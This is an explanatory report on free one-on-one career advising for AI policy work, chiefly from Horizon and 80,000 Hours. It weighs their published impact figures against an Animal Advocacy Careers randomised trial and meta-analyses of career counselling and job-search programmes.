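# One-on-one career advising for AI and emerging technology policy

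## What an advising call is, who offers one and who gets one

One-on-one career advising for AI policy is a free service that a handful of nonprofits offer to people who want to work on how governments deal with artificial intelligence. The core of the service is the advising call, usually held by video, in which an adviser helps someone choose or pursue a career path. Some organisations offer little more than the call, while others add months of mentoring, help with applications and even money. Advisees may be students who have finished a first internship or lawyers well into a second career.

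Two organisations matter most to a newcomer to US policy. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit in Washington, helps people with knowledge of new technologies move into government and think tanks. 80,000 Hours is a British nonprofit with close ties to effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good. It advises people on careers that address what it considers the world's most pressing problems, and since 2025 it has put most of its effort into advanced AI.

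### Why newcomers look for advice

Policy jobs in Washington are hard to understand from outside. Politicians cannot master every subject, so they rely on people they trust and settle many matters in informal conversation. 80,000 Hours, in *AI policy in the US government*, warns that 20 to 30 informational coffee chats are not unusual for someone trying to enter a new part of Washington's policy world. Gordon (2026), a recent congressional intern who now works at Horizon, writes in *How to make the most of your summer in DC* that the legislative director in an intern's own office might know that an allied office will soon have an opening. He rates one well-chosen coffee chat above a dozen exchanges at an open networking event, using numbers he admits he made up. Neither source counts how many jobs come through contacts, and both organisations make introductions as part of their work, so the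 size of the advantage is unknown.

Citizenship, location and party also limit who can get policy jobs. Most federal posts require US citizenship and a willingness to live in Washington or spend a lot of time there, according to 80,000 Hours. Green-card holders can get some congressional staff jobs, and many think tanks hire foreigners. Nearly all jobs in Congress are partisan, as are political appointments in the agencies, and a past donation to one party can disqualify a person from many jobs with the other. Career civil servants keep their jobs when a new president takes office, but 80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a junior civil service post because it takes so long to reach a senior one.

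Most federal jobs and internships in foreign policy and national security also require a security clearance, the government's background check on people who will handle secrets, and the check can cover the past ten years, according to the Alexander Hamilton Society's *Security Clearance Information*. Applicants cannot start early, because the intelligence agencies begin the check only after a conditional job offer, according to their *Security Clearance Process*. The Washington Center puts the average wait at three to six months for a Secret clearance and six to twelve for Top Secret. The highest level, with a polygraph test, takes a year to eighteen months or more.

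These rules limit which jobs some people can pursue, regardless of talent. A French engineer can realistically aim for a job at a think tank, but not at the National Security Council.

### What Horizon offers

Anyone can use Horizon's website, Emerging Tech Policy Careers, without applying. Its free guides cover working in Congress, think tanks and federal agencies; policy on AI, biosecurity and cybersecurity; and practical matters such as networking, internships and the options for foreign nationals. 80,000 Hours refers its readers to the site.

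Horizon has also invited readers of the site to fill in a Policy Career Interest Form. In text from 2024, it said it "may be able to match" them with opportunities suited to their background, but it did not promise a call or a reply. It is unconfirmed whether staff still use the form as of December 2026.

It is even less clear whether the public can book a standalone advising call with Horizon. In a 2025 advertisement for a *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Content)*, Horizon said it had helped more than 1,000 people through online seminars and one-on-one advising calls, but it didn't give separate figures. In its January 2026 advertisement for a *Program Director Talent*, it mentioned a continuing flow of advising requests and hundreds of one-on-one interviews and networking conversations a year. Horizon uses many of these conversations to steer promising candidates into its own programmes.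 There is no confirmed public sign-up for a standalone call, so anyone who wants one would have to write and ask.

The Career Accelerator, a part-time remote programme that Horizon launched in April 2025, is the one-on-one advising with published terms. *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* sets out the terms of the current round. Each participant has a mentor for nine months who works in policy and is often a current or former Horizon Fellow (the fellowship is a separate Horizon scheme of full-time placements lasting one or two years). Staff give participants career guidance, coach them on CVs, cover letters and writing samples, tell them about job openings, some of them unadvertised, and introduce them to hiring managers, experts, funders and possible collaborators. Optional training takes up to five hours a week for the first four to six weeks, and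 the rest of the programme usually takes less than two hours a week.

Participants can also ask for up to $100,000 to cover an unpaid or low-paid policy job, courses and conferences, or a move to Washington for a particular opportunity. They can apply before they have an offer. The maximum in 2025 was $50,000, and that year's *Horizon Career Accelerator Funding Request* form excluded tuition, equipment, and lobbying or campaign work. Horizon decides on funding separately from admission. It reported 45 people in the second cohort and 15 grants in its January 2026 advertisement for a *Program Director (Career Accelerator)*, so participants can't count on receiving the full amount.

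Horizon sets no minimum for education or work experience, but it wants people with some prior exposure to AI or public policy. Its examples range from undergraduates seeking congressional internships to professors and experienced policy staff who are new to AI. It cannot sponsor visas and generally expects participants to be already authorised to work in the United States, with exceptions for strong foreign candidates headed for graduate school or remote research. Applicants send a CV and short answers, and those who advance may have an interview, a paid work test and reference checks. Applications for this round closed on 21 June 2026, and the programme runs until May 2027. The next round has no confirmed date, so as of December 2026 the guides are the only help from Horizon that a newcomer can be sure of using immediately.

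### How a call with 80,000 Hours works

80,000 Hours mainly offers a single conversation, and only sometimes follows it with longer contact. The application takes about ten minutes. Applicants write a couple of paragraphs on their current thinking and don't need a worked-out plan, according to *Talk through what's happening in AI*, the invitation on the organisation's website in late November 2026. In *Resources you can engage with before applying to advising*, 80,000 Hours says it is much more likely to accept people who have explored its suggested reading, which includes its own articles, forecasts of rapid AI progress and books by philosophers such as Toby Ord, William MacAskill and Peter Singer. People who get a call therefore probably already share a fair part of the adviser's outlook.

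80,000 Hours uses software to screen applications first. It called the software an AI system in *Free, personalised, and impact-focused career advising*, the November 2025 version of its invitation, and now calls it an automated system. Staff based the criteria on more than 20,000 applications they had reviewed by hand and more than 6,000 calls. When the organisation is highly confident that a staff member would make the same decision, the software's decision may stand without human review. In many other cases, a person also reviews the application. Staff periodically check that the software's decisions still match their own, though matching staff decisions is different from predicting how applicants' careers turn out. Applicants can write in to request a second review.

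Applicants hear back within two to three weeks. Successful applicants get a link to book a call, choose their adviser and prepare. The choice of adviser matters for people interested in US policy because the advisers' backgrounds vary widely. In late 2026, the team included a former equity analyst, a machine-learning engineer and a Yale-trained lawyer who has worked in politics and emerging technology.

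In an older guide for applicants, Abigail Hoskin, writing as an adviser at 80,000 Hours, described the preparation as a document with questions about what the person counts as positive impact, which problems attract them and which careers appeal. It takes about an hour. She reported that advisees consistently named it as one of the most valuable parts of the process, and she linked a copy that anyone could fill in without applying. Some of the benefit therefore comes from thinking through the questions, which a person can do without an adviser.

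For someone early in a career, the conversation Hoskin outlined begins with their present situation and where it would lead by default. The adviser then sets the person's skills aside and asks which of the world's problems seem most pressing and why. Next they discuss personal fit, meaning how well the person is likely to do in a particular kind of work, and career capital, meaning the skills, contacts, credentials and reputation that open later opportunities. They finish with any upcoming decision and a plan for the next week, month, six months and year. People already committed to a field get different questions, such as how exactly they expect their work to lead to the result they want.

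In *Open position*, a 2026 advertisement for an adviser, 80,000 Hours asked for people who would judge, during the call, which introduction or piece of pushback was most likely to change what the advisee did next. Advisers do not usually edit CVs, review cover letters or rehearse interviews, because other services already do. Someone who knows which congressional internship they want and needs a better cover letter would get more from Horizon's Accelerator than from an advising call.

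After a call, advisers often introduce the advisee to other people. 80,000 Hours made more than 1,500 introductions in 2025, to hiring managers, funders and possible collaborators. It holds roughly 1,400 calls a year, so that is about one introduction per call, though some advisees may get several and others none. The head of the advising team wrote in *How to have high impact conversations* that the most obvious use of an introduction is to match a hiring manager with a suitable candidate. A specialist can also describe an ordinary day in the job, explain how they got in, or share knowledge that is hard for outsiders to find. Both sides receive some background by email first. At the time of Hoskin's guide, advisees could also agree to let staff recommend them for roles.

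After that, some advisers stay in touch if they can still help. 80,000 Hours doesn't guarantee a second call, but it is keener to offer one when something has changed, for instance when an advisee has finished a degree or narrowed a long list of options to two or three.

### Who gets a call, and what a refusal means

In its late-2026 invitation, 80,000 Hours favours people who could make a big difference soon, in their present job or a new one. This often means at least five years of work experience, "but not always". The organisation reasons that employers working on AI risk find experienced people the hardest to hire, particularly in policy, law, operations and management. The September 2026 invitation, titled *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career*, did not state this preference, and Hoskin's older guide described the typical advisee as early or mid-career, often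 between 20 and 40. Students may still apply. Established professionals need no background in AI and can come with one specific question.

Places were scarce well before this change. The figures below come from 80,000 Hours' review of 2023 to mid-2025, except for the last column, which is calculated from them by division.

| Year | Applications | Calls | Calls per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
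| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25 |
| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14 |

Applications grew tenfold in four years, but calls grew less than fivefold because staff time is limited. An adviser holds 10 to 12 calls a week, or about 500 a year, so one new hire can handle only a small share of a queue of more than 9,000. 80,000 Hours responded by becoming more selective, which cut the number of calls by about a fifth.

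The last column is not an acceptance rate. Some people apply more than once, some advisees have more than one call, and an application sent in December may lead to a call in January. Some of those accepted presumably never book. 80,000 Hours has also begun to seek out people who could contribute to AI safety soon and offer them calls, so some calls do not start with an ordinary application. The organisation describes all these numbers as its current best guess and has revised some of them since earlier reports. It is safe to say that selection became much tighter, but not that exactly 14 per cent of applicants succeeded in 2024.

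The same table is a reason not to take a refusal to heart. Between 2022 and 2024 applications rose by two-thirds while calls fell slightly, so a person could have been accepted in the first year and refused in the last with the same form. (The pool may also have become weaker as the organisation advertised more widely, which would explain part of the drop in the acceptance rate.) The decision can depend on whether an adviser knows of a suitable opening that month. Hoskin said the team sometimes turned away first-year undergraduates because the free career guide would help them more than a half-hour call. A refusal is only weak evidence about an applicant's ability, because reviewers look for "the ability to excel in a challenging career" but judge it from a ten-minute form. 80,000 Hours often points those it turns down to other people or reading, and its AI career adviser is open to anyone.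 Hoskin thought it perfectly reasonable to apply again after six months.

### Other services

Probably Good, another nonprofit, has a wider scope, advising people at all career stages and across many causes, whether they want comments on a definite plan or are only starting to explore. It also runs a job board and publishes guides. When asked whether people should go to it or to 80,000 Hours, Probably Good recommended applying to both. Their advice is not wholly independent, because 80,000 Hours helped shape Probably Good's service. Successif gives one-on-one guidance to experienced professionals who want to move into technical work on AI risk or into AI governance and policy, so it would suit a mid-career engineer or civil servant better than a student.

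80,000 Hours is the clearest choice for someone who wants a service based outside the United States. It consists of two British entities and prefers to hire its advisers in London, though it also recruits in Washington and San Francisco. Its calls are by video, and its listed criteria for advisees include no citizenship or work-permit requirement. Horizon's Accelerator focuses on US policy jobs and raises work authorisation at the start.

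## What the services' own records show

80,000 Hours reported that advisees rated the usefulness of their calls at an average of 6.03 out of 7 in 2024, and between 5.88 and 5.98 in each of the four years before. In its late-2026 invitation, 80,000 Hours says that 95 per cent of advisees would recommend advising to a friend and 76 per cent reported changing their plans to something with a higher impact.

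80,000 Hours gives no sample size or response rate for any of these results. It gives a year for the rating but no date for the two percentages, which might describe last year's advisees or everyone since the service began. It is also unclear how soon after the call people answered. Staff can count introductions without a survey, but 80,000 Hours doesn't say how many of the more than 1,500 it made in 2025 led to a conversation or a job.

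Because the response rates are missing, the survey figure could be far from the true share of callers who changed their plans. Suppose that 1,400 people had a call, 400 of them answered the survey, and 76 per cent of those 400, or 304 people, had changed their plans. The true share could be anywhere from 22 per cent, if none of the other 1,000 had changed their plans, to 93 per cent, if all of them had.

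### From a good rating to a benefit

Even if the 76 per cent figure is accurate, it does not show that the calls did any good. Suppose an economist rates her call seven out of seven and decides to look for a job on AI policy in the Senate. The call has changed her plan only if she would otherwise have carried on as before. She then has to get a job, which many people with good plans never do. The Senate office gains from hiring her only if the job would otherwise have gone to someone less suitable or stayed empty. Finally, her work has to do some good, and more than she would have done by staying where she was.

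The usefulness rating measures none of this, and the 76 per cent figure measures only changes of plan. The donors have to consider the runner-up because they fund the calls for their effects on the world, though the economist may not mind, since she benefits from getting a job she wanted either way.

Selection effects make it hard to tell whether the call caused even a change of plan. People apply for career advice when they are already thinking about a move, and staff then choose the applicants they expect to do well, many of whom already share their outlook. Some of these people would have moved within a year or two anyway, so an adviser could record a fair number of plan changes even if the advice had no effect.

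### Who answers and who gets quoted

80,000 Hours recruited respondents to its 2022 user survey in a way that was sensible for finding impressive cases but poor for estimating what share of users benefit, because it could favour people the organisation had helped. Staff advertised the survey in the newsletter, on the podcast and on social media, and emailed every advisee on record. They also wrote to people who had said that 80,000 Hours helped them get a specific job and to people whose plan changes they had already counted, according to the 80,000 Hours summary of the survey. Team leads sent personal messages to people their programmes had affected. The mailing did include some rejected applicants and people who had given negative feedback.

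About half of the 2,138 survey respondents said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, and 26 said it had reduced it. The complaints included demoralisation and being steered into work that didn't suit them. Twenty-six is probably an undercount, because people who left discouraged have little reason to open the newsletter or fill in a survey.

Testimonials are even more selective. 80,000 Hours (2014) took thirty very positive ones as a strong show of support. The 2026 invitation quotes five of the more than 8,000 people the organisation has spoken with. One directly credits advising with a job as assistant director of an AI research centre at Berkeley, and another writes that introductions played a big part in getting an internship at a Canadian AI institute. These accounts are good evidence that a call can lead to a job, but they can't show how often that happens. None of the five describes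 getting a job in US AI policy.

In *Our mistakes*, 80,000 Hours also admits that, in a call before 2019, an adviser was too relaxed about the risks of some biology research. The advisee published the research to advance their career and later regretted it, fearing that it might help others develop dangerous technology.

### How 80,000 Hours has counted its impact

80,000 Hours has tried for more than a decade to measure more than client satisfaction. *Plan change analysis and cost effectiveness*, its first detailed count, found 107 "significant plan changes" up to December 2013. A person counted if they had shifted their intentions by at least 20 percentage points, credited 80,000 Hours with the shift, and gave a plausible account of how it happened. Someone whose chance of choosing medical school rose from 55 to 75 per cent after reading a blog post would just qualify, even if they had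 not applied anywhere.

The cases came mainly from a user survey (58), with the rest from an evaluation of coaching, a blog post and the staff's own knowledge. About a quarter of the 107 people knew the team personally. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that it had more likely overstated its influence than understated it, and said it might run a randomised controlled trial of its coaching. It put the cost at about £3,500 per plan change, more than half of which was an estimate of what staff could have donated if they had taken well-paid jobs instead.

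A later definition, in 80,000 Hours' *New definition of a significant plan change*, relied even more on users' own reports. It counted anyone who said that 80,000 Hours had caused them to change their intended career path in a way they thought would increase their lifetime impact. Staff left the harder questions, such as whether the change was an improvement and whether other groups would have caused it anyway, to a separate evaluation every year or two.

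80,000 Hours (2016) recorded more than 200 significant plan changes in October 2016 alone, nearly twice as many as in its first three years. A year earlier, it had begun to rate each change by its estimated impact so that it couldn't meet its targets just by counting many small changes. A typical change rated 1 was someone pledging to give part of their income to charity, according to a staff comment in *80,000 Hours annual review released*. Staff valued such a pledge at about $7,000 in donations and a change rated 100 at more than $1 million, so a few large cases could outweigh hundreds of small ones.

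The ratings of those large cases turned out to be unreliable. In 2018 the organisation recorded ten new changes rated 100, as many as in all previous years combined, according to *80,000 Hours 2018 annual review*. Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, then asked some of the people behind the top changes for more detail about what they would have done without 80,000 Hours. Some described a much smaller role for the organisation than it had claimed. She estimated that the 2018 evaluation had overstated the organisation's impact on the changes it tracked by a factor of two. Five of the top changes later failed a stricter standard. 80,000 Hours called the overestimate the most important mistake it discovered in 2019. It had especially overestimated its impact on people with ties to effective altruism, whom friends and other groups were already helping to change careers.

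This episode is the best available evidence on how far to trust self-reports about advice. Staff had studied these cases more closely than any others, yet the estimate fell by half after an outsider asked a few more questions. The 76 per cent figure may have been checked less thoroughly than that.

Since 2019, 80,000 Hours has used two measures. It counts a "criteria-based plan change" when someone takes a new job or graduate course and there is at least a 30 per cent chance that they would not have taken it without 80,000 Hours. It studies the most valuable cases more closely and measures their value in "discounted impact-adjusted peak years", or DIPYs. A DIPY is roughly a year of someone's most productive work, weighted by how much good the work does and how much of the change 80,000 Hours caused, with later years counting for less.

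80,000 Hours (2020) reported 188 criteria-based changes and a net gain of 11 top changes that year. It also concluded that it had caused fewer changes in 2018 and 2019 than in 2017, despite a larger budget. The 2022 survey produced 266 criteria-based changes, of which staff thought 19 were the most impressive. If all 266 people had been at the 30 per cent minimum, 80,000 Hours would have caused about 80 of these changes. Most of the people named the website as the main influence, so advising can account for only some of the total.

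### The objection to impact weights

A DIPY estimate depends heavily on how much good the evaluator thinks the work does. Suppose a call raises someone's chance of spending ten years in AI policy by 30 percentage points, which adds three years on average. If an evaluator counts a year of that work the same as a year in the person's old job, then multiplies by ten because AI is so important, the call is worth 30 weighted years. Another evaluator could agree on every fact about the advisee but multiply by zero because they think the work achieves nothing, or by a negative number because they think it does harm.

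The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research, which advises donors, argued in a report on funding that organisations building the effective altruism community need cost-effectiveness analyses checked by outsiders. In the online discussion of the report, one of its researchers said that the impact weight was probably the largest source of uncertainty in the DIPY, and that he found the result hard to validate as an outsider. A former large donor to 80,000 Hours commented on the same report that the organisation clearly has influence but may push people out of work that is valuable by other standards.

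Staff at 80,000 Hours conceded much of this. One replied that DIPYs are very rough estimates that the organisation gives little weight, and that people can reasonably disagree about the priority of AI and therefore about much of its strategy. The person who had run its impact evaluation added that the measure lags by years and takes hundreds of hours to produce, and that even the same rater can score a case differently the second time. The organisation therefore also looks at user surveys, surveys by others and its own usage data. For one round of case studies, a third party did the interviews so that interviewees would feel less pressure to be kind.

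The reply is candid, but outsiders still can't check the estimates. A staff member explained in *80,000 Hours spin out announcement and fundraising* that much of the data contains personal details or comes from other organisations' private analyses. When 80,000 Hours advertised for advisers in 2026, it said a new recruit might take on extra projects, such as analysing whether advising works.

Someone who has already decided to work on AI policy can ignore most of this dispute. They need to know whether calls get people into jobs they would otherwise have missed, and those jobs can be counted without giving each one an impact weight.

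### What a useful career change costs

The 2026 advertisement offers a salary of $150,000 to $180,000 in Washington. A rough calculation based on that salary would leave out the cost of benefits, office space, management and screening thousands of applications.

Assuming 46 working weeks a year to allow for holidays, an adviser who holds 10 to 12 calls a week holds 460 to 552 a year, at a salary cost of about $270 to $390 per call. The real workload may be lighter. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* gives a target of roughly 300 calls for four advisers in the first quarter of 2026, which is 75 each, or fewer than six a week. At that pace, the salary cost is $500 to $600 per call. The update does not explain why the target is lower than the advertised workload.

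The cost of a useful career change is the cost of a call divided by the share of calls that cause such a change. The shares below are assumptions, except the first, which is based on reported plan changes and assumes that all of them were real, useful and caused by the call.

| Share of calls that cause a useful change | Salary cost per change, at 10–12 calls a week | Salary cost per change, at 300 calls a quarter among four advisers |
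|---|---|---|
| 76% | $360–$510 | $660–$790 |
| 20% | $1,400–$2,000 | $2,500–$3,000 |
| 5% | $5,400–$7,800 | $10,000–$12,000 |
| 1% | $27,000–$39,000 | $50,000–$60,000 |

The estimate varies by about a factor of two with the workload and by a factor of 76 with the assumed share. Nobody outside the organisation can say which row is right. The first is certainly too generous, for the reasons above. But if a useful change means a talented person spending several years in a better job, even $60,000 might be a fair price, so advising doesn't need a high success rate to be worth funding. Advisees can reasonably accept a much lower chance of success, because advising is free and takes only an application and a few hours.

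### Headhunting and the job board

80,000 Hours publishes better job figures for its other services than for advising. Its headhunters send hiring managers lists of promising candidates. Between 2023 and mid-2025 they ran 491 searches and learned of 24 placements in which the search made some difference, or about one for every 20 searches. 80,000 Hours reported that in 15 of these, all from 2025, the employer hired someone who had not applied by another route and whom it was not otherwise considering. That is fairly strong evidence that the search led to the hire, though not that the person did the job better than the next candidate would have.

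The service has grown since. De Santis reports in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*, a post from August 2026, that it has helped place more than 40 people since 2025 and ran 187 searches for 79 organisations in a single quarter. "Helped place" may be a looser test than the earlier one. About half of the people employers eventually hired had never been in the headhunters' database of more than 16,000 candidates.

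The job board has more recorded placements, but weaker evidence that it caused them. 80,000 Hours knows of 142 people who found an opportunity on the board and got it in 2024, and thinks the true number could be up to three times as high. It reported that a later survey of 91 employers found about 181 more placements. These totals include fellowships and volunteer positions, and some of the people would have seen the same vacancy elsewhere.

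The review of 2023 to mid-2025 gives applications, calls and the usefulness rating for advising, but not the number of jobs that resulted. Advising is harder to trace, because a call may change a decision that someone makes two years later, and some of its successes may appear in the job-board totals. 80,000 Hours stopped headhunting in January 2021, partly because early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective. But that comparison is now old. The organisation restarted headhunting in 2023 and has since used AI to cut the staff time for some searches from several hours to as little as five minutes.

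### Horizon, Successif and Probably Good

Horizon publishes how many people it has taught, advised or funded. These figures don't show how many of those people later found policy jobs, or would have found them anyway. It is unconfirmed whether Successif or Probably Good has published job outcomes for its advisees.

Horizon's fellowship can easily make its advising look more effective than anyone has shown. A fellow working in Congress was placed there directly, which is evidence for the fellowship but little evidence of what a call or a mentor achieves. 80,000 Hours also includes Horizon Fellowships in its job-board placements, so one person's move to Washington could appear in both organisations' records.

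## What controlled trials of career advice show

A randomised controlled trial addresses the selection effects that weaken the services' own records. Researchers decide at random who receives the service, so the two groups should start out alike. No published trial appears to have tested advising for AI policy. The closest is by Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity founded in 2019 that helps people find work improving the lives of animals. It tested one-to-one calls of about an hour, similar in style to those of 80,000 Hours.

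### The closest trial

Animal Advocacy Careers (2021) received 134 applications for a career advising call. It invited 68 applicants, chosen at random, and emailed the other 66 to apologise that it couldn't offer them one. Of the 68 invited, 62 had a call. The charity surveyed both groups six months after they applied. It had registered its plans for the study in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards.

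The survey covered four outcomes. The first was attitudes, meaning people's views on which causes matter most and their inclination towards effective altruism. The second was career plans, including intended study, internships, jobs and longer-term aims. The third was career-related behaviours, meaning steps people had taken, such as applying for a role, getting one or joining a directory of animal advocates. The fourth was how much people thought their expected impact had changed, which they rated in a single question.

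The invited group scored 1.05 points higher on behaviours on average, but this score adds up steps of very different value. A new job, for example, matters far more than joining the directory. The share of people reporting a new role that they thought could help them do good for animals was about 10 percentage points higher in the invited group. The differences were similar for substantially changing how much they gave or volunteered, having several in-depth conversations about their career, and joining the directory. The difference was about 20 percentage points for changing which charities they supported. Few of these separate differences were statistically significant, meaning larger than chance alone would usually produce.

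The invited group also rated their expected impact 0.48 points higher, equivalent to a quarter of them moving up one step on the scale, for instance from "no change" to "somewhat higher". This measure is self-assessed, like the plan changes that 80,000 Hours reports. The charity found no effect on attitudes. Calls most directly aim to change career plans, but the difference in plans was not statistically significant. It was about as large as the 0.67 points that the charity found for an online course with more than twice as many applicants, so the trial may have been too small to detect an effect of that size.

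The control group had also just received a refusal email. If it discouraged some of them, part of the gap comes from the refusal rather than the calls. But they were free to get advice elsewhere, and if they did, the calls would look less useful than they were.

### Missing answers and small numbers

The trial's most serious fault is differential attrition. Many people in both groups never completed the second survey, and the control group lost more people.

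Differences in who answers a follow-up survey can make an ineffective service look effective. Suppose the calls had no effect and 20 people in each group found a new role. In the invited group, 50 people answer the survey, including 17 of the 20 who found a role, perhaps because they are grateful and want to share the news. In the control group, 40 people answer, including only 10 of the 20. Among those who answered, 34 per cent of the invited group and 25 per cent of the control group found a new role, a gap of nine percentage points. The survey could also understate a real benefit if discouraged people in the control group stopped answering, because the remaining respondents would make that group look more successful than it was.

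A commenter who had helped with the study recalled that the people left in the two groups differed in traits recorded before the trial began, which suggests that people did not drop out at random. He pointed to a standard way of calculating best and worst cases, which removes people from the group with the higher response rate until the two rates are equal, starting with the most successful people for one estimate and the least successful for the other. In the invented example, the estimates range from a loss of 5 percentage points to a gain of 16.

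Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reanalysed the charity's data using different methods. It found effects of similar size, but none was statistically significant. This is only mildly reassuring, because the reanalysis relied on the same incomplete answers. After further checks, Animal Advocacy Careers was somewhat more confident that the calls had helped, but accepted that it couldn't be sure.

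The result would have been uncertain even if everyone had answered. If 30 per cent of the invited group and 20 per cent of the control group had found a new role, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would have run from about 5 points in favour of the control group to 25 points in favour of the calls. The trial is weak evidence that calls help, and they may make no difference.

### Checking people's jobs on LinkedIn

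The charity also looked applicants up on LinkedIn in late July and early August 2021 and compared their roles with the ones they had when they applied. This avoids the survey's worst problem, because staff can look up people who don't answer their emails. It also gives applicants less opportunity to please the charity with generous answers. Animal Advocacy Careers called the results promising.

Someone still has to judge which jobs are better for animals, and the commenter suggested giving that task to an outsider who doesn't know who had a call. Some people have no LinkedIn profile or rarely update it, and a career call might prompt someone to create or update one. LinkedIn also can't show whether the runner-up for a job would have done it just as well.

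The follow-up came only 7.5 to 13 months after people applied, which is probably too soon. According to a 2023 review from Charity Entrepreneurship's Research Training Program, Animal Advocacy Careers later told evaluators that it expects a lag of 6 to 24 months between its help and measurable results. Charity Entrepreneurship helped to found Animal Advocacy Careers, so the review was not fully independent. By November 2022 the charity had counted 11.5 placements, after adjusting for their importance and for what would have happened anyway. By September 2024 it had counted 54, and it attributed the increase partly to this lag and partly to better programmes.

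The delay could be even longer in US policy. A person who accepted an intelligence job soon after a call might still be waiting for a security clearance when the researchers looked at their profile.

### Calls compared with an online course

Animal Advocacy Careers ran a parallel trial of a free online course lasting about nine weeks. The course taught the basics of animal advocacy and effective altruism and ended with help writing a career plan.

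| | One-to-one calls | Online course |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 134 | 321 |
| People invited | 68 | 161 |
| Take-up | 62 had a call | 120 did at least a tenth, 42 finished |
| Staff time to set up and run | About 15 weeks | About 10 weeks |
| Staff time for each extra person | About 2 hours | Almost none |
| Participant's time | About 1 hour | About 10 hours |

The calls took about 3.5 times as much staff time per applicant as the course. The charity guessed that the calls did slightly more for each participant but that the course was slightly better value. In its rough model, an expanded course was about twice as cost-effective as expanded calls, but the charity gave the exact figures little weight because small changes in the assumptions changed the result so much.

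Each service accepted applicants at random, but people chose which service to apply for. Those who applied for a call tended to know more about effective altruism already, so they may have had better plans to begin with and less to gain. Comparing the two trials therefore can't show which service works better. The difference in cost is much clearer, but it matters mainly to the charity and its donors. For the advisee, the call takes less time, at one hour instead of ten.

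### Ordinary help with choosing a career

Researchers have studied ordinary career counselling far more often, mainly with students. Whiston, Rossier and Hernandez Barón review several meta-analyses in *Evidence Based Practice in Career and Workforce Development Interventions*. One covered 47 studies and 4,660 people and found an average effect of 0.30 standard deviations. Another, by Brown and Ryan Krane, covered 62 studies and 7,725 people and found 0.34. An effect of 0.34 would put the average person who had counselling ahead of about 63 per cent of those who had none.

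In controlled trials, people who received career advice usually did better on a questionnaire than people who did not. Most of the studies measured how decided people felt or how confident they were about choosing a career, and few recorded whether anyone got a job. The CDI, the British professional body for career advisers, says in its 2025 list of reviews that one set of studies tended to show changed attitudes more than effects on employment or education. The benefits can also fade. In a study of French clients, the effect fell from 0.62 just after counselling to 0.44 six months later.

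Brown and Ryan Krane found larger effects in programmes that included more of five ingredients: written exercises, individual feedback, information about the world of work, examples of people who had succeeded, and help in building support among friends and family. Programmes with none of them had an average effect of 0.22, against 0.45 with one, 0.61 with two and 0.99 with three. Later work tested random combinations of other ingredients and found no similar pattern, so the number of ingredients alone doesn't seem to explain the result. But nobody randomly assigned the five ingredients across these studies, and programmes with three of them may have differed in other ways, such as having better counsellors.

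A call with 80,000 Hours can include most of the list. The preparation document is a written exercise, the adviser gives individual feedback, and an introduction to someone in the field can supply information and an example. But the call is only one session, and Brown and Ryan Krane found that effects grew with the number of sessions up to four or five, then declined, though another meta-analysis found no pattern. If Brown and Ryan Krane are right, Horizon's nine months of mentoring has an advantage over a single conversation, provided that mentor and participant meet several times.

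Having a person involved also seems to matter. A 2003 meta-analysis found that programmes without a counsellor did worse than every other kind, and that computer guidance worked better when combined with counselling. The study long predates chatbots that can discuss someone's career, so it is poor evidence about today's AI advisers.

There is much less evidence on advising by video. *Do Online Career Counseling Interventions Work?* (2026) pools 14 studies of online counselling, with 1,721 participants. Some of the studies have weaker designs than a randomised trial. The paper covers psychological outcomes, not jobs, so the newest research does not show whether an online call helps people get hired.

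### Help with finding a job

Studies of job-search programmes measure whether participants find work. *Effectiveness of job search interventions* (Liu, Huang and Wang, 2014) combined results from 47 programmes. Researchers had tested some with random assignment and others with weaker comparisons. Participants' odds of getting a job were 2.67 times those of the control groups.

The study found that participants' odds of finding work were 2.67 times higher. *'Motivation enhancement' key for success in job training programs, study says* (Martinovich, 2014), a university news release about the study, describes participants as 2.67 times more likely to find work, which is a different and usually larger effect. If 30 per cent of people would find a job without help, odds 2.67 times higher mean that about 53 per cent find one with help, whereas being 2.67 times more likely would mean about 80 per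 cent.

The odds of employment rose most in programmes that encouraged people to be proactive (5.88 times), set goals (4.67) and enlist support from others (4.27). Practice in self-presentation (3.40) and lessons in job-search skills (3.32) also went with higher odds. Liu and colleagues found that programmes raised employment only when they combined skills training with help staying motivated. The gains were smaller for people aged 35 to 50 (1.80 times the odds) than for younger people (4.05). This suggests that a service like 80,000 Hours, which now favours experienced applicants, may help them less than it would help younger people, although a jobless 45-year-old in one of these studies may have little in common with a lawyer moving into AI policy.

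There is good reason to doubt that most programmes achieve this much. Carranza and McKenzie (2024) review evidence from developing economies and report that skills training raised employment by only 4 percentage points on average. The two results don't contradict each other, because training a young unemployed person is a different service from coaching someone through applications, and labour markets differ. Still, the 23-point gain in the example above would be extraordinary for a single call.

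The University of Michigan's JOBS programme has some of the best evidence, because researchers tested it in randomised trials and followed people for two years. Two trainers lead five group sessions that build unemployed people's confidence in job hunting and prepare them for setbacks. Whiston and colleagues report that participants had higher re-employment rates and incomes than the control group two years later. Participants in a Finnish version of the programme were more likely to be in work or vocational training after two years.

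### Jobs taken from other applicants

A trial can show that coaching helps people get hired without showing that it does any good overall. Suppose 20 equally good applicants compete for ten posts, so that each has a 50 per cent chance, and a charity coaches half of them. If seven coached applicants and three of the others get posts, an ordinary trial would report success rates of 70 and 30 per cent. Coaching raised one group's chances by 20 points and lowered the other's by 20, so the 40-point gap is twice the benefit to the coached applicants, and the number of posts filled is the same as it would have been without coaching.

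Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2013), in *Do Labor Market Policies have Displacement Effects?*, designed a very large trial in France to detect whether job seekers who get help displace those who don't. It covered job-placement assistance for young, educated job seekers in 235 local labour markets. The researchers randomly set the share of eligible people in each area who would be assigned to the programme (none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all), then randomly picked the individuals. This let them compare job seekers without help in areas where many others had it with similar people in areas where nobody did.

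After eight months, people assigned to the programme were significantly more likely to have a stable job. But the gains didn't last, and Crépon and colleagues found that the gains came partly at the expense of eligible job seekers who got no help. The harm to those job seekers was greatest in weak labour markets and where participants competed mainly with other educated workers. The programme had very little net benefit.

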